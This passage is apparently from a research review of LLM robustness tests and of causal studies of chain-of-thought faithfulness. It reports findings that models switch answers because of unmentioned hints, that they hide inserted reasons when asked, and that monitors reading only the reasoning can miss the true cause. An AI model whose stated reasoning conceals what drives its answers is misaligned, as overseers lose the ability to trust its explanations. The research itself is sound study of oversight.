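| Riddles, by Fascendini and colleagues | ten | people's scores on both versions | type of reasoning in each answer |
| Everyday questions, by Li and colleagues | ten | twins without the hidden condition | effects of goal and distance |
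| Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues | six | people's scores on the originals | causes labelled by a language model |

The riddle test isolates insensitivity to content best, because it combines repeated runs with evidence that the edited questions are easier for people. None of the tests controls equally well for surface effects. That would require rerunning the original question and having people check that each rewording kept its meaning. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier robustness tests, which usually mix the effect of an edit with the effects of domain knowledge, multi-step reasoning, ambiguity or distraction.

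Logic problems allow stricter control of difficulty. Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?*, generated sets of simple either-or conditions and asked models whether all the conditions in a set could be true together. A program can vary the structure and wording of such problems independently. For one type of contradictory set, the open model GPT-OSS 120B answered correctly 91.7% of the time with 5 conditions and 40.0% with 100.

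These problems also show why a test needs questions with different correct answers. Llama 3.3 70B was right about every consistent set of 10 conditions but recognized none of the contradictory sets of 5 conditions. It seems to have answered "consistent" almost regardless of the content.

### How common the two failures are in late 2026

Of these tests, only Humanity's First Exam covers the strongest models of late 2026. On its text questions, the top nine models got all 16 tries right in 83% to 97% of families. The small average difference between originals and variants fits Kirtane and colleagues' finding that rewording barely affected GPT-5. Surface sensitivity remains, but on simple text questions it now seems to affect at most a few answers in a hundred.

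Insensitivity to content was much more common in tests built from familiar problems than in Humanity's First Exam. Scores fell by an average of 52 points on RoR-Bench in early 2025 and 34 points on the altered riddles in 2026. In Humanity's First Exam, only 8% of wrong answers, or about 0.8% of all answers from the 18 models, came from a model solving the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise. Misreading images caused 73% of wrong answers. A language model assigned these causes, so the shares are approximate.

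The 0.8% figure does not show that the newest models have overcome the problem, because most of the exam's questions do not resemble a famous puzzle. The rate on questions that do must be higher. More reasoning may help with some of these questions. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its family score on mathematical and symbolic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. But RoR-Bench found little benefit from long reasoning in the models of early 2025. Running the riddle pairs on current models with reasoning turned on would test directly whether they still answer a memorized question instead of the one they are given.

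## Written reasoning as the mediator between question and answer

Many models now write a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can be the mediator in place of the properties of the question considered so far, such as its wording or its true result. A change to the prompt may change the answer by changing the model's reasoning, which is the indirect effect. It may also change the answer while the reasoning stays the same, which is the direct effect.

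The split between direct and indirect effects matters because people read the reasoning to learn why a model gave its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treat chain of thought as a way to interpret a model. It argues that the text alone is not enough for this and recommends causal tests.

### Pairing a prompt with the reasoning for another

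Suppose a model chooses option A on a multiple-choice question. An experimenter adds the sentence "A professor thinks the answer is B", and the model writes new reasoning and chooses B. The experimenter saves both pieces of reasoning, places each of them after each prompt, and lets the model write only the final answer. These are invented probabilities of B:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
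|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | 0.85 |

The total effect of the hint is 0.80. The pure direct effect is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 and the pure indirect effect is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40, which leaves an interaction of 0.20.

The lower left cell is the nested counterfactual Y(1, M(0)), the model's answer to question 1 when it is given the reasoning it wrote for question 0. When the two variables are a question's content and its surface wording, nobody can write the question this cell requires, because the same words carry both. Written reasoning is a separate text that follows the prompt, so an experimenter can copy it word for word from one question to the other. Most of the evidence comes from open models because the model must accept inserted reasoning.

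The copied reasoning may not fit its new prompt. If the prompt asks for 50 times 10 and the reasoning calculates 50 times 20, the model's answer shows how it handles a contradiction that rarely arises in normal use. Hints cause less of a mismatch, particularly when the reasoning never mentions them. An experimenter can check the fit by calculating the copied text's probability under the new prompt, much as Mahale did for an agent's steps that were held fixed.

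The reasoning may end by stating its answer, as in "so the answer is B". The model can then copy the B, regardless of what produced that sentence. Copying makes the indirect effect larger and the direct effect smaller. Cutting off the reasoning before its conclusion would reduce this problem.

Finally, two runs on the same prompt can produce reasoning that leads to different answers, and that difference would be mistaken for an indirect effect of the hint. A careful experimenter would sample several texts for each prompt, and also some for a prompt with a harmless extra sentence.

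### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

To test reasoning with hints, researchers usually add a hint that points to a new answer, keep the questions on which the model switches to that answer, and call the reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A hint could shape the reasoning without being mentioned in it, and they used mediation analysis to look for this.

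Their hints always pointed to an option that the model had not chosen, and came in three kinds:

- Professor: a sentence before the question says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a particular option.
- Metadata: a tag in XML, a format for machine-readable labels, gives the option.
- Black Squares: solved examples in the prompt mark each correct option with black squares, and the new question has the same mark on the hinted option.

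Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B) answered three sets of questions. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need several unstated reasoning steps, OpenbookQA has multiple-choice questions on elementary science and common sense, and ARC-Easy has simple science exam questions. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B, answered only StrategyQA and OpenbookQA. The table shows how often the larger models switched to the hinted answer, and how many of those switches came with reasoning that did not acknowledge the hint.

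| Model | Hint | OpenbookQA: switched (of 500) | Not acknowledged | StrategyQA: switched (of 229) | Not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Professor | 174 | 120 | 92 | 73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Metadata | 488 | 471 | 194 | 188 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Black Squares | 6 | 6 | 33 | 32 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Professor | 84 | 55 | 143 | 110 |
| Qwen-3-32B | Metadata | 156 | 147 | 173 | 165 |
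| Qwen-3-32B | Black Squares | 65 | 65 | 52 | 51 |

The counts of unacknowledged hints are rough. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. On 100 hand-checked cases, it found only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and 36% of those it reported were correct. For the mediation analysis, the researchers applied a stricter condition, requiring that the reasoning contain no words related to the hint. None of Qwen-3-32B's reasoning on OpenbookQA met this condition for the professor hint, so that case has no estimate, even though the judge model had counted 55 texts as not acknowledging the professor.

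Zaman and Srivastava measure the pure direct and pure indirect effects on the probability of the hinted answer. They calculate both as in the example above, so the two need not add up to the total effect. They give the sizes of the two effects only in charts.

For the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was also clearly non-zero for Llama-3.3-70B on both of its datasets and for Qwen-3-32B on StrategyQA. On OpenbookQA, the direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma-3-4B but smaller for Llama-3-8B.

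For the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect. Zaman and Srivastava's explanation is that this hint gives the answer outright, so little reasoning is needed. The result of a second test is consistent with this. When they replaced Llama-3.3-70B's reasoning with three dots and left the metadata hint in the prompt, the model switched away from the hinted answer on 1 of 471 OpenbookQA questions and none of 188 StrategyQA questions.

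Qwen-3-32B had negative indirect effects for the metadata hint on both sets. The reasoning it wrote with the hint, when placed after the original prompt, made the hinted answer less likely than its original reasoning did. The hinted reasoning apparently contained arguments against the hint, while the hint's direct effect made the hinted answer more likely. The negative indirect effect can't be very large, because the model originally preferred another option and the probability of the hinted answer can't fall below zero.

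For Black Squares, the indirect effect was generally larger than the direct effect. The researchers take this as a sign that a subtle hint works through the reasoning, but ordinary instability in the model's answers could also explain it. Almost any edit to a prompt changes a few answers, as Yang and colleagues found with paraphrases, and on a yes-or-no question every changed answer matches the hint. If the edit leads the model to write different reasoning, such a change looks like an indirect effect. Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer on only 33 of 229 StrategyQA questions and 6 of 500 OpenbookQA questions, so instability could account for a good share of the switches. Marking every option with black squares would be a useful control.

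The indirect effects for the professor hint are harder to dismiss, because that hint moved many more answers. They show that a cue can change a model's argument without being named in it. In some of the printed examples, the hinted reasoning contains a false step that the original lacked. In another, the model stretches "electrical path" to mean a physical path that must be free of obstacles. A reader who checked these arguments could notice that they were bad, even though the word "professor" never appears in them. When the direct effect dominates, as with metadata, even a careful check of the argument may reveal nothing.

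The researchers also sampled 128 responses per question and measured how often at least one response in a smaller group mentioned the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, the figure was close to 0.9 for groups of 16, which they read as evidence of incomplete reasoning. But a 13% chance of a mention in each response would also give 0.89 across 16 independent responses, and at that rate a reader who sees only one response would usually see no mention of the hint.

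### Four possible graphs

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) had already treated the reasoning as the mediator in the classic three-variable graph, with the question as the input and the answer as the output. They tested twelve models on StrategyQA, GSM8K and a set of questions about causes, and found that the models did not reliably use their reasoning steps when answering. GPT-4 wrote the altered questions and, for models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, the reasoning. For those smaller models, the experiment shows how a model responds to reasoning it is given, which may differ from how it uses its own.

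Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, asked which arrows into the answer are present at all. They kept the question the same and changed either the reasoning or the instruction around it, for example by adding a suggestion of a wrong answer. This gives four possible graphs:

| Graph | Does the reasoning affect the answer? | Does the instruction affect it directly? |
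|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | yes | no |
| Common cause | no | yes |
| Full connection | yes | yes |
| Isolation | no | no |

They regard the chain as the ideal. In the common-cause graph, the reasoning is more like an explanation of an answer that the model has reached in some other way. GPT-3.5 fitted a different graph on each of these three tasks, where the figures are its accuracy:

| Condition | Addition | GSM8K | ProofWriter (logic) |
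|---|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | 78.2% | 74.2% | 52.0% |
| Errors inserted into the reasoning | 76.4% | 1.8% | 42.7% |
| Correct reasoning supplied | 76.8% | 100% | 77.7% |
| Own reasoning, wrong answer suggested in the prompt | 22.8% | 74.6% | 50.3% |
| Graph | common cause | causal chain | full connection |

On addition problems, neither errors nor corrections in the reasoning changed accuracy significantly, but a wrong suggestion in the prompt lowered it by 55 percentage points. When the reasoning was wrong, GPT-3.5 still gave the right answer 65% of the time, and GPT-4 74%.

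Across four models and six tasks, Bao and colleagues found 4 chains, 5 common causes, 10 full connections and 5 isolations. These labels depend on whether each effect is statistically significant, and therefore on the number of questions. A drop of 1.7 points after the wrong suggestion counted as an arrow on ProofWriter, with 600 questions, but a larger drop of 2.5 points did not on FOLIO, a logic test with 204 questions.

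### What changed with reasoning models

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, repeated the analysis with reasoning models, which write a long passage of thinking, then a shorter explanation, then the answer. The reasoning models fitted the ideal chain in 63% of cases, compared with 30% for ordinary models. Their reasoning had no significant effect in 6% of cases, compared with 47% for ordinary models.

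The gain seems to depend on how developers train the model. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned partly or mainly through reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program can check, each fitted the chain on five of six tasks. That is only two tasks more than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model, and three smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which each fitted it on three.

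A case can also count as a chain, the ideal graph, when the effect is weak. Corrupting DeepSeek-R1's explanation on LogiQA, a test of logical reading, lowered its accuracy only from 80.7% to 74.0%, but the drop was significant, so the case counts as a chain. On multiplication, the same kind of edit lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 99.0% to 65.2% and GPT-4's from 81.6% to 4.0%. Both cases count as chains, but GPT-4, the older model, depended far more on its written steps. Corrupting DeepSeek-R1's long thinking passage while leaving the explanation alone made almost no difference on any task, perhaps because the explanation already contained what the answer needed.

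The two studies also gave GPT-4 different labels on two of six tasks and the larger Llama 2 different labels on four, probably because Fu and colleagues used fewer kinds of edit.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern on commonsense and analytical problems, where written reasoning often helps little. Models trained on another model's reasoning relied heavily on their own written reasoning, while ordinary models and other reasoning models often used it to justify an answer after the fact. How much the reasoning influences the answer seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the training.

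### Editing a checklist or a code trace

When a model reasons in free text, it is hard to say what the answer should be after an edit to the reasoning. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this problem by using structured steps from which the right answer follows by a fixed rule. In RiceChem, for instance, a model marks a student's chemistry answer against a list of true-or-false items and adds up the points. If the researchers change one item from true to false, the correct score changes by a known amount.

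The study tested twelve ordinary models on four such tasks, with the reasoning mode of the Qwen 3 models turned off. The table shows how often the final answer followed from the steps, averaging the study's figures over the twelve models.

| Task | Before the edit | After the edit | Both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (grading) | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 70% | 55% | 46% |
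| TabFact (claims about tables) | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| CRUXEval (running code) | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues measure the problem as the gap between the first and last columns, about 18 to 23 points on three of the tasks. Part of that gap exists because passing two tests is harder than passing one. For example, Falcon-3 3B was consistent 85% of the time both before and after the edits on AVeriTeC, but still had a gap of 10 points. Comparing the first two columns is fairer, and shows a real loss on fact-checking and code, a small one on grading, and a gain on tables.

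Some of the failures were also calculation errors. When the models could pass the steps to a program that applied the rule, the gap usually fell below 3 points. This task is much easier because the model only has to copy the edited steps, and the question cannot directly affect the answer. The result shows that the models could read the edits, but not that they would have used them without the program.

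Code is the clearest case of a direct route. Each question contains a short function and its input, and the model writes down the variables' values line by line before it predicts the output. Qwen3-235B's predictions agreed with its own trace 74% of the time and with an edited trace 17% of the time. It could work out the output from the function without using the trace. Ignoring an edit that inserted a false value was arguably right, although the measure counts this as a failure. The models were generally worse at accepting corrections than at following inserted errors, which is harder to justify. Stronger instructions to follow the edited steps helped little. Training on examples of doing so helped more, and on RiceChem it raised Qwen3-8B's rate of passing both tests from 52% to 73%.

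### Whether an arithmetic answer is fixed in advance

If a model's answer is fixed before it starts to write, the written reasoning can only justify that answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, tested whether this happens on small arithmetic puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". They trained linear probes to read the values of A and B from the model's hidden state at each point in the text.

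For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe found A 17.9% of the time before the reasoning began and 100% of the time during it. The figures for B, which takes one step instead of two, were 50.5% and 100%. Eight other models gave similar results. For five of the nine models, the probe's score for A before the reasoning was exactly 17.8%, which suggests that those probes were predicting the most common digit.

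The researchers then copied hidden states from one puzzle into a second. Copying the states at the written reasoning often changed the final answer to the first puzzle's answer, while copying those at the question had little effect. The most recent reasoning steps had the largest effect. The models therefore computed their answers to these puzzles as they wrote.

The finding is limited to tasks that need the steps. Kudo and colleagues also made the models follow a set format and did not study how the question shapes the reasoning. They report that on sports questions, which a model can answer from memory, Cox (2025), in *Post-hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, could predict a model's final answer before it had written any reasoning, but had much less success on a logic task.

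In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) studied dependencies between individual steps in more realistic problems. They had OpenAI's o3 solve 1,671 problems from GSM8K, MATH500 and the AIME competition. A program then worked backwards from each answer to the question, linking every mathematical expression to earlier ones that shared a term with it. For example, it would link "4 + 5" to an earlier "4". The resulting graph shows possible routes from question to answer, whereas Paul and colleagues had treated the whole reasoning as a single mediator.

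The researchers then gave these solutions to fifteen open models and blocked their access to the expressions in the graph, which made the models far less certain of the answer. On GSM8K, blocking the expressions changed the answer 70.9% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for blocking all the other words. On the harder problems, the two rates usually did not differ significantly, so the words between the formulas mattered there too.

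This is good evidence that models use the mathematics in a solution they have been given. It is weaker evidence about their own reasoning, because o3 wrote all the solutions and the researchers kept only correct ones. The graph also includes any place where the solution states the final answer, so blocking the graph stops a model from both following the steps and copying the result. The method does not work for commonsense questions, which have no formulas to link.

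### What a large effect by either route means

A large direct effect means that part of the prompt changes the answer without acting through the written reasoning. If that part is a metadata tag, a person who monitors only the reasoning will miss why the model answered as it did. But the question itself can also affect the answer directly. A model that receives "What is 50 times 10?" with the reasoning for 50 times 20, and answers 500, has a large direct effect because it ignored reasoning that did not apply.

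A large indirect effect means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is correct. When GPT-3.5's reasoning contained random numbers, the model followed them, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 1.8%. The professor hint shows that the reasoning can also depend on a cue.

A reason in the written reasoning can also change a model's answer even if the model doesn't later give that reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the reasoning that said to leave out Einstein because he was human and the writer hated humans. Across 50 lists, the share of answers with the expected name fell from over 99% to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and to 8% for Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. The prompt had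 not changed, so the whole effect came through the reasoning. When asked why the name was missing, the models gave the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases.

A large indirect effect is also consistent with a model that settles on an answer before writing its reasoning. Suppose the hint immediately leads the model to choose B, and it then writes a case for B that ends with "the answer is B". That text will still produce B when placed after the original prompt. Zaman and Srivastava treat their indirect effects as evidence that the reasoning was not purely an afterthought, but reasoning written to justify an answer already chosen would produce the same effects. Probing for the answer before the reasoning starts, as in the arithmetic puzzles, would help to distinguish such reasoning from reasoning that determines the answer. Cutting the text off at several points would also help, by showing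 whether the probability of B rises as the argument develops or only when the conclusion appears.
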